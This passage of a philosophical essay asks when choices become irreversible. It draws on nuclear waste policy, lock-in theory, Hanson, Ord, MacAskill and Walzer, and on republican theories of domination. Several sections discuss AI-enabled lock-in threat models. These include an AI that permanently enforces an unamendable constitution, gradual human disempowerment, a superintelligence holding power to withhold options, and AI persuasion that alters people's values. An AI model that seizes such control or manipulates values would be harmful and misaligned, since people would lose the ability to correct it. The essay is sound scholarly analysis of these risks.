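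French law tries to keep the early stages open to revision. A 2016 act requires the planned repository near Bure, in eastern France, to remain reversible for at least a hundred years. Each generation must be able to continue building and filling it, or to reconsider earlier decisions and choose another solution. Operation must begin with a pilot phase, and the repository stays open unless parliament authorises its final closure.

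The Asse mine in northern Germany shows what can happen without such a plan. Between 1967 and 1978, workers put about 126,000 containers of low- and intermediate-level waste into this former salt mine, with no intention of removing them. Water later began leaking in, and in 2013 parliament ordered that the waste be retrieved. The preparations alone will take decades and cost billions of euros.

A rising reversal cost is therefore not always a reason to object. With a repository, people accept the rising cost in return for safety, and they know in advance how it will rise. A reversal cost may also stop rising, as in Germany's nuclear exit. As a repository ages, the waste packages corrode, which makes retrieval harder, but the radiation weakens. Caesium-137, one of the main sources of penetrating radiation in the waste, loses half its activity every thirty years, so only about a thousandth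 remains after three centuries.

### Lock-in and escape velocity

Writers on advanced AI describe changes that might have no such ceiling. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a given time if an extremely well-informed observer would have been notably uncertain about it before then, but would see far fewer possibilities as likely afterwards. In the series of purchases above, lock-in happens with the fifth buyer. Human extinction also counts as lock-in, although no amount of spending could reverse it.

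The three authors argue that artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI able to do any task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make extreme lock-in feasible. Its owners could store a detailed set of goals in many places and use error correction to keep the copies exact. If they feared that a system's goals had drifted, they could start an original copy and ask it to judge. An institution built this way, with no rival of comparable power, might pursue the same goals for millions of years. The authors argue that this is possible, but they don't argue that anyone is likely to do it.

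In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines leaders of a world government who are fairly sure of staying in power for ten years. They use that time to secure another twenty years, and those twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return may come long before anyone has the technology to rule forever. MacAskill also includes rulers who could still change course but never will.

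Escape velocity requires the risk of losing power in each period to shrink quickly, even as the periods get longer. Suppose the first period lasts ten years, each later one is twice as long as the one before, and the rulers have a 90 per cent chance of surviving each. After ten periods, or 10,230 years, their chance of still being in power is about 35 per cent, and it keeps falling towards zero. If they also halve the risk each time, from 10 per cent to 5, then to 2.5 and so on, their chance of never losing power is about 81 per cent.

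In the past, rulers could not reduce that danger for long, because they died, their successors wanted different things, and rivals or new inventions upset their plans. MacAskill's argument depends on AI removing most of these sources of change at about the same time. That is a large assumption, but even a moderate probability that it is true would be enough to make the first ten years worth worrying about.

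In a later essay, *Bootstrapping to viatopia*, MacAskill hopes to use the same process for good. The country that leads in AI might pause development for a month, then extend the pause if it needed more time to think. Or the world might adopt a constitution for a single year and then renegotiate it. A commenter objected that a series of ever longer constitutions could itself gradually lead to lock-in. The objection is fair, and the risk probably depends on whether people have to renew each arrangement or have to fight to end it.

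Faster technological progress would make all of this harder. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) that AI systems doing research could produce a century of technological progress in less than a decade, while people and institutions would still need about as long to make decisions. If costs and incomes both moved ten times as fast in the example above, the burden would double about every 17 months and grow roughly sevenfold over a four-year parliamentary term.

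### When each step can be undone but the sum cannot

Reversal costs can rise without anyone seeking permanent power. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and five co-authors argue that humanity could lose control through a long series of ordinary decisions to let AI do work that people used to do. Governments currently have to take some account of their citizens because they need taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Companies need workers and customers. If AI systems take over more of these roles, governments and companies can neglect people with fewer consequences for themselves.

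A government could undo almost any one of these handovers. If a city replaces its tax inspectors with AI, it can hire inspectors again. But the new inspectors would have to deal with companies whose accounts only AI systems understand, and would take their disputes to courts that also rely on AI. With five such systems there are 10 pairs that may depend on each other, and with twenty there are 190, so the possible connections grow much faster than the number of handovers. Competition also makes reversal harder, because a company or country that goes back to human labour alone may lose to those that don't.

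An official who examines each handover separately could therefore be right, by the standard of the cost view, to approve every one, and still contribute to a loss that nobody can reverse. The growth-rate test handles this better if someone measures the cost of undoing all the handovers together. Kulveit and his co-authors argue from incentives and offer no measurements, so how fast this cost rises is unknown. AI might also lower the cost, for instance by training new inspectors quickly or explaining the accounts to them.

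### Whether lock-in is as common as it looks

In their 1995 article *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, the economists Liebowitz and Margolis reply that most supposed lock-in is either efficient or escapable. An early choice may have lasting effects that do no harm, or it may prove to be a mistake that nobody could have recognised at the time. They count lock-in as a market failure only if people know, or could have known, of a better alternative that would repay the cost of switching, and still don't take it. They found no convincing case of this.

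Their explanation is that mistakes create opportunities for profit. In one of Arthur's examples, the first buyer gets 10 from technology A and only 4 from B, although B becomes the better choice once more than thirty people use it. Arthur expects everyone to choose A. But if someone owns B and knows its potential, they can pay the first few buyers to adopt it and recover the money from later buyers.

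The history of video recorders supports those who doubt that an early lead is decisive. Sony introduced Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for two years. Recorders using the rival VHS format, which had a longer playing time, arrived in 1977, and by the middle of 1979 they were outselling Beta by more than two to one. However, the market shifted to VHS while few households owned a recorder.

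This criticism weakens the view's evidence more than its logic. Liebowitz and Margolis want to know whether markets waste opportunities, so they are untroubled by a mistake that would now cost more to correct than the correction is worth. But that kind of mistake is the problem for a society that wants to change course, even if an economist calls it efficient. Liebowitz and Margolis also include the difficulty of organising a switch in its costs, which makes it hard to classify any long-lasting arrangement as a failure.

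Their remedy also requires someone who can own the better alternative and profit from it. Sony's competitors could expect to profit from a better recorder than Betamax, but nobody owns a constitution or can collect a fee from everyone who would benefit from a better one. Political entrepreneurs do sometimes win office by promising reform, but only while elections work.

New technology can also lower a reversal cost that has risen for decades. Arthur's best-known example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard, which spread because typists learned it and manufacturers copied it. Changing the layout once meant replacing the machine. It now takes a few seconds in a computer's settings, although the typist still has to retrain. The price of solar panels fell by roughly 90 per cent in the 2010s, making it much cheaper for countries to undo a century of investment in coal. Anyone applying the growth-rate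 test in 2005 would probably not have foreseen that fall.

But people cannot assume that an invention will rescue them. Many companies worked on better solar panels because they could sell them, whereas a government that has suspended elections will not pay for research into removing it. The argument from progress is more convincing for machines than for rulers, who can also use new technology to make their rule harder to reverse.

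### Where the four votes lead

Vote A, to dismantle the nuclear power stations, follows the German pattern, in which the reversal cost rises for some years and then levels off. The vote is costly to reverse, and parliament would save a great deal by reversing it in the first year instead of the tenth.

Vote B, which lets the government suspend elections for as long as it likes, may be fairly easy to undo in its first week, because opposition parties, independent judges and newspapers still exist and officers may hesitate to fire on a crowd. Every year in office gives the government time to replace the judges and promote loyal officers. If it does, the vote is foreclosing, which is why protest in the first month is more useful than protest in the fifth year. The wording of the proposal alone does not show that the vote will become harder to undo, but few governments would leave this much freedom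 unused.

The test works less well for Vote C, to close the last institutes for a technical skill and destroy their archive. The reversal cost rises for several decades but may then level off, or even fall as science in general advances. Taken literally, the test would classify the vote as only costly to reverse, which doesn't help a country that needs the skill in year forty. A more sensible version would count a choice as foreclosing if the cost of reversing it is likely to exceed what people can pay during the years when they may need to do so.

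In Vote D, an AI system receives the permanent task of enforcing a constitution that no one may amend. If the system can defeat any opposition from its first day, the reversal cost is enormous from the start and need not grow. A test based purely on growth would put Vote D in the same class as an expensive dam. Supporters can reply that the system would probably become stronger while people forgot how to govern without it. That may well be true, but the vote would be no safer if the cost stayed the same.

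## The view that no usable line exists

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that the line between foreclosing and costly choices can guide decisions. In response to a plan for humanity to postpone its irreversible decisions, he argues that changes that are very hard to reverse happen all the time, and that nobody could prevent them without controlling most of what people do. A separate objection, based on self-determination, is that even a perfectly clear line would not entitle anyone to stop a people from crossing it.

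### Putting off the decisions that last

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord divides humanity's future into three stages. People first reach existential security, where the risk of extinction or permanent collapse is low and stays low. They then spend a long time working out what they want, which Ord calls the long reflection. Finally, they act on the answer, for example by redesigning human biology. Until that last stage, they put off any bold action that could permanently settle large parts of the future.

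The plan lets people leave the hardest questions for later. Ord told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, that humanity does not yet need to know what goodness is and only has to avoid the futures that are clearly among the worst. He told the writer Andy Fitch that the reflection could last for centuries, and described it as a public conversation that people could join if they wished while others pursued different projects. MacAskill, who has also promoted the idea, has spoken of it lasting ten thousand years or even a million.

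MacAskill has since described a more general goal, which he calls viatopia. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he defines it as an intermediate stage at which society is heading for one of the best futures open to it, even if nobody yet knows what that future would look like. He compares it to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to survey the terrain. The long reflection is one form viatopia could take.

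During a long reflection, people mainly hold back, whereas to reach viatopia they may have to act quickly, because it requires wealth, scientific knowledge and the ability to avoid war. MacAskill also wants viatopia's institutions to be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them. In an interview with Wiblin (2026), he compared this to the convention that wrote the US Constitution, which locked in a way of making decisions but left room for experiment. An irreversible decision on the way to viatopia is therefore not necessarily a mistake. But MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, so somebody still has to judge which decisions rule out too many.

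### Small choices that add up

Hanson's 2021 argument starts with the choices people make in ordinary life, such as where to live, what work to do and how many children to have. These choices are correlated because people copy each other and respond to the same prices and inventions.

Small choices have a larger combined effect when they are correlated. If 100 million people each picked one of two options by tossing a coin, the more popular option would typically win by about 10,000. If some shared influence gave each person a 51 per cent chance of picking one option, that option would win by about 2 million. Nobody could tell the two situations apart by examining one person's choice.

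Hanson argues that within a few decades such choices add up to changes so broad and deep that people could reverse them only at enormous cost, even if reversal is possible in principle. For example, South Korean women had about six children each in 1960 and fewer than one by 2018. A population needs about 2.1 children per woman to stay steady. Even at 1.4, each generation is two-thirds the size of the last, and the great-grandchildren's generation is about 30 per cent of the original. Later couples can have bigger families, but restoring the population would take several generations.

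Hanson next argues that change of this kind is normal, so people who want to prevent it can't focus only on a few dramatic decisions. An agreement among the nine governments that have nuclear weapons could in principle prevent nuclear war, but preventing slow social change would require supervising eight billion people. Hanson thinks coordination this strong would deserve to be called "world government".

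China shows what controlling birth rates alone can involve. From about 1980 to 2015, the government limited many couples to one child, and officials imposed heavy fines and sometimes forced women to have abortions or be sterilised. After the government relaxed the rule, births rose for a year and then fell in each of the next seven. The government had pushed births down, causing terrible suffering, but could not raise them again when it wanted to.

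Finally, Hanson argues that the control might never end. People who grew up in a static world devoted to discussing values would see it as proper, even ideal. If ending it required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the proposal. Suppose that ten blocs of countries vote every 25 years, that all must agree, and that each has an independent 80 per cent chance of agreeing. Each vote then has about an 11 per cent chance of success, so the control lasts a little over two centuries on average. If habit lowers each bloc's chance of agreeing to 50 per cent, the average rises to more than 25,000 years.

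Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time. His objection is to a general ban lasting centuries.

Ord's public conversation sounds much milder than that. But if everyone else carries on with other projects, their choices will keep adding up. This version avoids tyranny only by letting most practically irreversible change go ahead, so it needs a narrower idea of which decisions to postpone.

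Supporters can also argue for a shorter wait. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), an essay defending the idea, concedes that nobody could freeze progress for a thousand years, and says Ord never meant his proposal to be that exact. It argues that with help from AI, people might make more intellectual progress in a few years than they otherwise would in a thousand. A short pause would leave less time for small choices to accumulate. But MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to speed up technological change too, so the shorter wait helps only if thinking speeds up more than everything else.

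Waiting is also worth little unless people learn from it. The essay points out that earlier societies would have taken slavery to the stars. That is a good reason to doubt present values, but it doesn't show that reflection corrects them. Slavery ended in large part because of slave revolts and wars, alongside moral argument. In his book review *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), Hanson doubts that expert deliberation has done much to change values.

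The review also discusses what MacAskill calls the lock-in paradox, that people need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replies that any central power strong enough to do this might make one set of values permanent. MacAskill seems to share some of this worry. He told Wiblin that he favours distributing power widely, because any single ruler would probably have the wrong moral views and would be less likely to reflect on them. But distributing power more widely also means that more people have to agree before anyone can postpone anything.

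### Whether safety can come before the big decisions

Felix Stocker, another critic, objected in 2020 to the order of Ord's stages. He argued that humanity could not remove the risk of extinction without radically different political structures, perhaps including a global government able to overrule people who acted in their own interest. Setting up such a government would be at least as momentous as most of the decisions people were supposed to postpone. *Long reflection*, an entry on the effective altruism website EA Forum, makes the point more generally. People constantly have to trade off reducing risk against keeping options open, so it may not make sense to treat security and reflection as separate stages.

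Arms control shows the trade-off on a smaller scale. In 2020 Ord urged the United States and Russia to renew New START, a treaty that limited their nuclear arsenals. It allowed only one extension, of up to five years, and either country could withdraw at three months' notice. The two governments extended it in 2021, and it expired in February 2026. Because the treaty left both countries free to change course, it gave the world no lasting security. A permanent treaty with inspectors whom no government could dismiss would have provided that security but taken away the freedom to change course.

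Stocker's point is very damaging to a strict sequence of stages, but less so to viatopia, which doesn't require one. The distinction between foreclosing and costly-to-reverse choices is still useful, because if people must make some lasting decisions early, they have more reason to ask which security measures their successors could end.

### The right to make lasting mistakes

Even if everyone agreed on where the line was, the people in a democracy would arguably still have a right to cross it. In *Philosophy and Democracy*, the political theorist Michael Walzer (1981) argues that they have "a right to act wrongly", because their claim to rule rests on who they are rather than on what they know. Since the law binds them, they can be free only if they also make it.

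Walzer imagines two buttons on his desk, one that would enact policy A and one that would enact policy B. He is convinced that A is right, but the people have chosen B. He thinks he must press B, because knowing the right decision does not give him the right to make it.

This seems to extend naturally to lasting decisions. If a people may make only decisions it can take back, somebody else is deciding how far to trust it, as the law does with children when it lets them cancel their contracts. Few people would rely on its promises, since it could always withdraw them. In 1905 Norwegians voted by 368,208 to 184 to leave their union with Sweden. They could not have reversed this alone, because a new union would have needed Sweden's consent. A guardian that blocked every decision voters could not take back would have denied Norway its independence.

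International law also treats the power to make binding commitments as part of self-government. In March 1921, during the war between Poland and Soviet Russia, German officials stopped the steamship *Wimbledon* from carrying munitions for Poland through the Kiel Canal. The Treaty of Versailles had opened the canal to ships of all nations at peace with Germany. Germany argued that its right as a neutral country to stop such cargoes was an element of its sovereignty, which it could not have given up in advance. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice rejected this argument. It held that a state does not abandon its sovereignty by binding itself in a treaty, because the power to make such commitments is part of sovereignty. The principle is more persuasive for commitments that a people freely chooses than for this treaty, which Germany signed under threat of invasion.

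Walzer, however, limits the people's right to act wrongly. They may not single out individuals or groups for special treatment. They also may not renounce their future right to decide, or destroy the institutions, such as debate and elections, that make their decisions democratic. John Stuart Mill similarly thought that nobody could use their freedom to sell themselves into slavery. Walzer accepts that someone may have to enforce these limits, "against the people if necessary". He worries much more about also requiring the people to decide correctly, because that would give power to whoever claimed to know what was correct.

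A stricter believer in self-determination might call Walzer's limits arbitrary, since a people that cannot give up voting is not fully sovereign either. The best answer is probably that the voters would be giving up other people's votes as well as their own. Norway's decision also bound later generations, but they still had a parliament and could ask Sweden for a new union. If a people renounces its right to decide, its descendants have no comparable way to undo the choice.

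### Clear cases without a sharp line

People can tell noon from midnight even though nobody can name the minute when dusk turns into night. Similarly, difficulty in classifying a currency reform doesn't imply difficulty in classifying human extinction. Hanson relies on a distinction of this kind when he contrasts ordinary social change with "a few exceptional and localized existential risks", which he thinks people could prevent with much less control. He has shown that very high reversal costs are too common to justify stopping people, but not that every narrower test fails. His argument is therefore a serious problem specifically for anyone who would use Andrae's practical irreversibility as grounds for a ban.

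A sceptic could make a stronger case by pointing out that clear cases are rare. Suppose officials review 10,000 public decisions a year, of which 10 are foreclosing. If they correctly stop 9 of those 10 and wrongly stop one in twenty of the rest, they will also stop about 500 harmless decisions. A test that is right about 95 per cent of the time would therefore be unworkable. Officials would need one that hardly ever gave a false alarm, such as one they could apply to the wording of a proposal.

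Protecting only the means to reconsider comes closer to this. A court can require a government to hold elections without supervising how many children people have or what they buy. Many democracies already protect elections and free speech this way, and none needed a world government to do it. Hanson's argument about intrusive control therefore has little force against this narrower aim, which Walzer's argument supports.

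The difficulty returns when small private choices gradually weaken a society's ability to reconsider its decisions. Thousands of American newspapers have closed since 2005, largely because readers and advertisers moved online, though no majority voted to leave towns without reporters. Forcing people to buy newspapers would be intrusive, but a government could subsidise local reporting without forbidding anything. Such remedies won't always exist. If people voluntarily handed most of their political thinking to AI systems, for example, it is hard to see how anyone could stop them without controlling what they did at home.

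Hanson's fear of control that never ends also remains, because a guardian of elections could become as permanent as a guardian of everything else.

### The four votes without a line

Neither argument gives a reason to stop Vote A, the dismantling of the nuclear power stations. Countries often change their energy supply, and if this change is a mistake, it is the kind that Walzer thinks a people has a right to make.

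The same verdict applies to Vote C, which closes the last institutes for a technical skill and destroys their archive. Skills also die out without any vote, when young people choose other trades. If a guardian stopped Vote C because skills must never disappear, it would also have to make some people learn dying trades to be consistent. This is a reason not to forbid the vote, but it doesn't justify losing the knowledge. A foreign university could offer to copy the archive without overruling anyone.

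A belief in self-determination without limits has the awkward result of protecting Vote B, the indefinite suspension of elections, because a clear majority understands the proposal and wants it. Walzer would not protect it, because it prevents future democratic action. Hanson's worry about intrusive control doesn't support the government's case either, because a court that required an election date would not interfere in anyone's daily life.

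Vote D, which gives an AI system the permanent task of enforcing an unamendable constitution, also fails Walzer's test, because the people would renounce their right to decide their own constitution. It also closely resembles the outcome Hanson fears from a long reflection, in which a central power maintains a fixed order, people grow used to it, and nobody can end it. In the example of the ten blocs, a unanimous vote would have ended the arrangement, but after Vote D even a unanimous vote could not change the constitution or end its enforcement.

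## Reversible by whom: present people, their successors or a superintelligence

The AI system in Vote D could stop enforcing the constitution at any moment, and the government in Vote B could call an election, but the people bound by these votes could not make either happen. Saying that a choice "can be undone" is therefore incomplete without saying who could undo it and by what means. Some of the disagreement between the views comes from leaving this out. Economists usually think of whoever would pay for the reversal, democratic theorists think of the people the choice binds, and those who worry about destroyed knowledge think of anyone skilled enough to rebuild it.

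Pols and Romijn treated irreversibility as relative to a party and counted the means that party could acquire later. Counting those means matters much more for a society that may one day have a superintelligence's help than for a citizen who might save up for a lawyer.

### One vote, three verdicts

Vote C closes the last institutes for a technical skill and destroys their archive. Suppose the country regrets this forty years later, when all the staff have died but a foreign library has a partial description of the process. Like the manufacturing instructions in the earlier example, the description omits six settings that must all be right at once, which leaves a million combinations to try.

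| Who searches | Combinations left to try | Trials a day | Longest possible search | Verdict on Vote C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People with the methods of the year of the vote | 1,000,000 | 10 | 274 years | Foreclosing |
| Successors with automated laboratories | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 100 days | Costly to reverse |
| A superintelligence that rules out most combinations by theory | 100 | 10 | 10 days | Hardly costly at all |

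The vote and the surviving evidence are the same in each case. Only the searchers' abilities differ.

Voters who judge reversibility by present methods alone will be too pessimistic. In the 1750s, workers at Herculaneum, a Roman town that Vesuvius buried in AD 79, dug up hundreds of carbonised scrolls. Most attempts to unroll them seriously damaged them, and an eighteenth-century scholar could reasonably have called the texts lost forever. Since 2023, researchers have used X-ray scans and machine learning to read passages in unopened scrolls. But the workers are said to have thrown away some of the first scrolls as charcoal, and scanning cannot recover those texts.

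Voters who count on a superintelligence to reverse a choice make the opposite mistake. They are betting that it will exist in time, that their country will have access to it, and that it will be able to reverse the choice. If the chances are 70, 80 and 90 per cent, each assuming the earlier conditions hold, the chance that all three hold is about 50 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally against leaving every problem to a later, well-behaved superintelligence, partly because some problems will arrive before it does and some chances to act will close early.

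It seems reasonable to judge a choice by the means of reversing it that people have, or have good reason to expect, by the time they may need them. Vote C is then foreclosing if the country may need the skill soon after the last experts die, and possibly only costly to reverse if the need is a century away.

### What a superintelligence could not bring back

Some losses would probably be permanent whatever help people had, such as the loss of information that has left no usable trace. As far as physicists know, burning a document scatters its contents among ash, smoke and heat without erasing them at the most fundamental level. But some of the heat then leaves the Earth as infrared light, which nothing can overtake. Unless current physics is wrong about that limit, even a superintelligence couldn't reconstruct the document.

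A superintelligence could rediscover how to make a material, because the chemistry would be the same. It could not recover an arbitrary fact, such as a random ten-digit code in the archive, if no copy survived, because all ten billion possible codes would fit the remaining evidence equally well. Vote C therefore destroys some knowledge about nature, which is recoverable in principle, and some knowledge about the institutes' own past, which may not be.

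Even a superintelligence might not be able to reverse a death. It might build a convincing imitation of someone from letters, recordings and other people's memories. But a person who wrote a million words left about six million characters, while a human brain has something like 100 trillion synapses, or roughly 17 million for each character. General knowledge of brains would fill in a great deal, but the superintelligence would have to invent the rest. Even a perfect copy might be a new person, for the same reason that a perfect copy of an extinct species might be a new species. Companies have frozen a few hundred bodies in the hope of later revival, but whether any of those brains keep enough structure is speculation, and nearly everyone who has died in a war left no preserved brain to revive.

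Resources can also go too far away to recover. A sufficiently determined civilisation could catch the spacecraft Voyager 1, which left Earth in 1977 and is about a light-day away, but it might not be able to catch much faster craft. Forethought's essay on path-dependence estimates that minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small craft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the galaxy, and to other galaxies too. Suppose people launch one at 99 per cent of the speed of light and regret it a year later. A radio signal calling it back would take 99 years to reach it, or 999 years if the craft were travelling at 99.9 per cent, and whatever is on board would still have to agree to turn round.

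*AGI and Lock-in* gives a related example, in which independent groups send waves of space settlers in different directions and global coordination becomes permanently impossible. The scenario is speculative because nobody can build the necessary spacecraft today, but the limit that would make it irreversible, the speed of light, is among the best-tested results in physics. The same work mentions that usable energy will eventually run out, which would limit even a civilisation that made no mistakes.

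A superintelligence might well be able to restore the wish to go back, unlike these other losses. Doorn's example was a people who grow up without migratory birds and never miss them. A superintelligence could show them recordings, or bring back a small flock and let them watch. It could perhaps also alter their brains so that they longed for birds, but then it would be reversing the choice to satisfy a wish it had created itself. If people saw the evidence and still didn't care, the superintelligence could undo the loss, but nobody would want it to.

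### Keeping an option by another's leave

Suppose only a superintelligence can restore the skill that Vote C destroyed. Whether the country has kept the option then depends partly on whether a country can be said to have an option that someone else can withhold.

Republican political theory, named after the ancient Roman republic, deals with this kind of dependence. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, defines a person as dominated in a choice if another agent has the power to interfere in it more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, penalizing it, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. Pettit imagines an employer who could fire a worker for speaking about the government but lets the worker speak freely at election time. The worker still speaks only by permission, like a Roman slave with an indulgent master. *Digital Domination*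 (2025), which applies the theory to AI, uses an earlier definition of Pettit's in which the agent can interfere "with impunity and at will". Good intentions don't remove domination on this account, but a court that would reliably stop the agent from interfering does.

One could reply that refusing to help isn't interference, just as a surgeon who declines to operate takes away nothing the patient could have done alone. This reply is fair if people had already lost the skill when the superintelligence arrived and it only declines to help. The reply is much weaker if the system could also stop them from reinventing the skill. It is also weaker if the country closed its institutes because the system had offered to supply the skill on demand, since people then gave up their own option because they relied on the offer.

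An economist would ask how likely a refusal is. If the system would refuse one request in a thousand, while human institutes would fail one time in ten, relying on the system looks a hundred times safer. Pettit agrees that people should worry more as interference becomes more likely, but holds that the power to interfere is a separate reason to worry, however unlikely its use. Pettit also distinguishes an existing agent's power to interfere from the possibility that such an agent will appear. A country that passes Vote C in the hope of future help is therefore only risking domination. Once the system exists and can remove the option, the domination is real, even if the system never uses that power and people don't know that it could.

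Thomas Simpson and Niko Kolodny object that almost any group of people could band together against someone, so Pettit's theory implies that everyone is always unfree. Pettit answers that a group that hasn't formed is not yet an agent with any power. On his view, hostile racist customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back them up, but not if they would first have to discover what they have in common. This answer may save the theory for human crowds, but it doesn't apply to a superintelligence, which would already be an agent and would presumably know its own strength.

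Kolodny prefers a different complaint, that people should not have to be anyone's inferiors. As Pettit reports it, only natural persons can stand in this relation, so a machine could not make people its inferiors, although whoever controlled the machine could make them theirs. Whether a person or a machine holds the power may matter a lot for people's dignity, but it matters less for their options, because a parliament that needs permission to recover a skill cannot recover it if either a company or a machine refuses.

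Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies Pettit's theory to a superintelligence with a limited public role. The usual republican remedies are to replace officials, narrow their mandate or strengthen oversight. Legislators can apply these remedies to a central bank because they understand enough of what it does. Rost argues that if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself, these remedies have no obvious target, and a formal right to override the system is worth little unless people can use it in practice. Rost adds that Pettit's theory assumes people can tell when an interference is arbitrary, so it needs new work before it covers a system whose reasoning they cannot follow.

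Rost suggests using several systems that check one another. If three systems each independently refused a request 10 per cent of the time, all three would refuse it only once in a thousand times. If they are copies of one model, they will tend to refuse the same requests, so all three could refuse close to one time in ten. Systems that can easily coordinate may also form the kind of group that Pettit thinks dominates.

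Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of superintelligence, worried in *Free to Optimize* (2009) that help can be too exact. In his example, an AI that wants someone to have a million dollars predicts that they will earn $999,750 and gives them $250. Although the gift is small, if the AI would have topped up any other amount, the person was going to end up with a million whatever they did. An AI that gave everyone a flat million and then left them alone would be more generous but control them less, because each dollar they earned would be extra. Yudkowsky's tentative solution is a world with better rules, stable and simple enough for people to plan around, as they plan around gravity. In *What I Think, If Not Why*, he imagines a superintelligence that sets up such rules, fades into the background and vanishes when people no longer need it.

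For Vote C, the rule might require the system to restore a lost skill whenever a parliamentary majority asks, without judging whether the request is wise. This is better than having to ask for a favour, although a system strong enough to break the rule would still have the power that troubles Pettit. A more complete remedy is for the system to recover the skill once, train a new generation of specialists and help them write a new archive, so that the option belongs to people again. This won't work for skills that no human can learn.

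Until something like this happens, it is more accurate to say that the system can reverse the loss than that the country has kept its option. That may be tolerable for most skills, as it is for a small country that relies on foreign engineers. It is not tolerable when the country has lost the means to reconsider, because people who need the system's consent to dismiss it cannot correct a mistake about it.

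### Rulers who could change course and never do

Depending on someone else to reverse a choice is a problem because they might refuse. But even people who face no refusal or other obstacle may never reverse it. In Forethought's essay, MacAskill considers defining lock-in as a state that society cannot leave. He rejects this definition because it leaves out powerful people who could change their minds, and society with them, but will instead keep shaping it in the same way indefinitely. He regards some of these as the central cases that a definition ought to cover.

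A choice isn't necessarily foreclosed just because people won't reverse it. Britain could switch to driving on the right, though it almost certainly won't, and a country that will never bring back slavery isn't trapped by having abolished it. Asking who can undo the choice removes part of the difficulty. If a dictator could restore elections but refuses, the choice is reversible for the dictator and foreclosed for everyone else, so there is no need to decide whether "society" can reverse it. *AGI and Lock-in* allows for such cases by describing institutions that are stable against everything except certain people's decisions.

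Some rulers, or whole peoples, may bind only themselves. It then matters whether their chance of changing course is small or zero. A ruler with a one in a thousand chance of a change of heart each year has a 63 per cent chance of at least one in a thousand years. MacAskill expects that future technology could let a ruler live that long, and could also let people fix their own beliefs. A zealot might choose to be so certain of a religion that no evidence could change their mind, and a party loyalist might do the same to prove their devotion. Some of these preferences would include a wish to keep them, as when someone chooses to obey a teacher and to go on wanting to obey. He thinks ordinary people might come under social pressure to make themselves permanently unable to accept views that their community finds abhorrent.

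Such a ruler can still restore elections in the sense that nothing outside the ruler's own head prevents it. But the ability to reconsider requires some sensitivity to reasons. Someone who would change course given strong enough evidence still has that ability, even if the evidence never arrives. Deleting the sensitivity removes the ability, even if the person freely chose to delete it.

### Persuading people and altering them

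Most people get their first values from parents, schools and neighbours, without choosing them. So anyone who objects to altering people's values has to explain why doing so would be worse than what happens in an ordinary childhood.

*Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* (2023) argues that values are changeable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to change them in both ways. It concludes that such systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. If an option-preserving superintelligence froze everyone's present values to protect them from manipulation, it would prevent legitimate changes too, and so take away one of the main ways societies correct themselves.

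In a book on genetic engineering, Jürgen Habermas argued that people can revise or reject their upbringing but that a genetic programme is different, according to Metapsychology's review of the book, *The Future of Human Nature*. The reviewer finds the argument confused, because genes do not work like a program and parents shape character just as powerfully by other means. The reviewer seems right about genes, but this does not refute Habermas's observation that people can reject their upbringing. Surveys suggest that about a third of American adults no longer have the religion in which their parents raised them, so upbringing often fails even though it is powerful. A technique for installing a religion that failed only one time in a million would differ from upbringing in this respect, whether it worked through genes, drugs or lessons.

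Persuasion, at its best, gives people reasons that they can examine and reject, whereas alteration changes the standards they would use to examine them. A superintelligence could blur this distinction using only true statements, if it could predict which facts in which order would move a particular listener. One test would be to have it argue the opposite case to similar people. If it persuades 95 per cent of its listeners whichever side it takes, the merits of the question have very little effect on what they conclude. Nobody has shown that persuasion this strong is possible, but the test would also be informative for weaker systems.

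### A population content by design

MacAskill thinks a future dictatorship might not need to frighten anyone. Most of its population would probably be AI systems, and with enough technology its rulers could choose the preferences of human children as well. Citizens designed to approve of the regime would never rebel, so the rulers would not need to watch them. He adds that a society could fix its successors' views in this way without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones replace them. If moral progress works similarly, a generation that designs its successors to share its opinions could end that progress, even if it only meant to pass on its beliefs.

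Philosophers have debated a closely related question about artificial servants. Petersen, in *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), defends making intelligent creatures that want to serve human ends. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that if such beings have moral status, designing them to serve willingly would violate their autonomy. The case for permitting the same thing with citizens is that nobody has overridden their wishes, since they never wanted anything else, and that every earlier generation also received its starting values from people it did not choose.

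But their contentment is weak evidence that they have kept their options. In Pettit's theory, people can be dominated without knowing it, but only by an agent, and the designers may all be dead. In that case nobody has power over the citizens, yet they may still be unable to change course. The other views have trouble too. Courts, newspapers and elections all work, a repeal would cost nothing, and the archives are complete, so by most of the tests the society's choices are as reversible as any in history.

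The missing element is again sensitivity to reasons. If the designers made their successors strongly like the constitution but left them able to drop it after a disaster, they influenced those successors heavily without foreclosing the choice. If no disaster could change anyone's mind, the choice is foreclosed, even though no one alive objects. An observer would find it hard to tell these two populations apart while the constitution worked well, because both would praise it and decline to amend it.

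## How often societies have undone choices that looked final

No ruler has yet managed to design a population that never objects, so dictators have had to rely on police, propaganda and rewritten constitutions, and many have lost power anyway. A sceptic could conclude that democratic theorists are too quick to call the suspension of elections foreclosing. If societies usually reverse such choices, perhaps only extreme cases such as human extinction are foreclosing.

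### Counting recoveries since 1900

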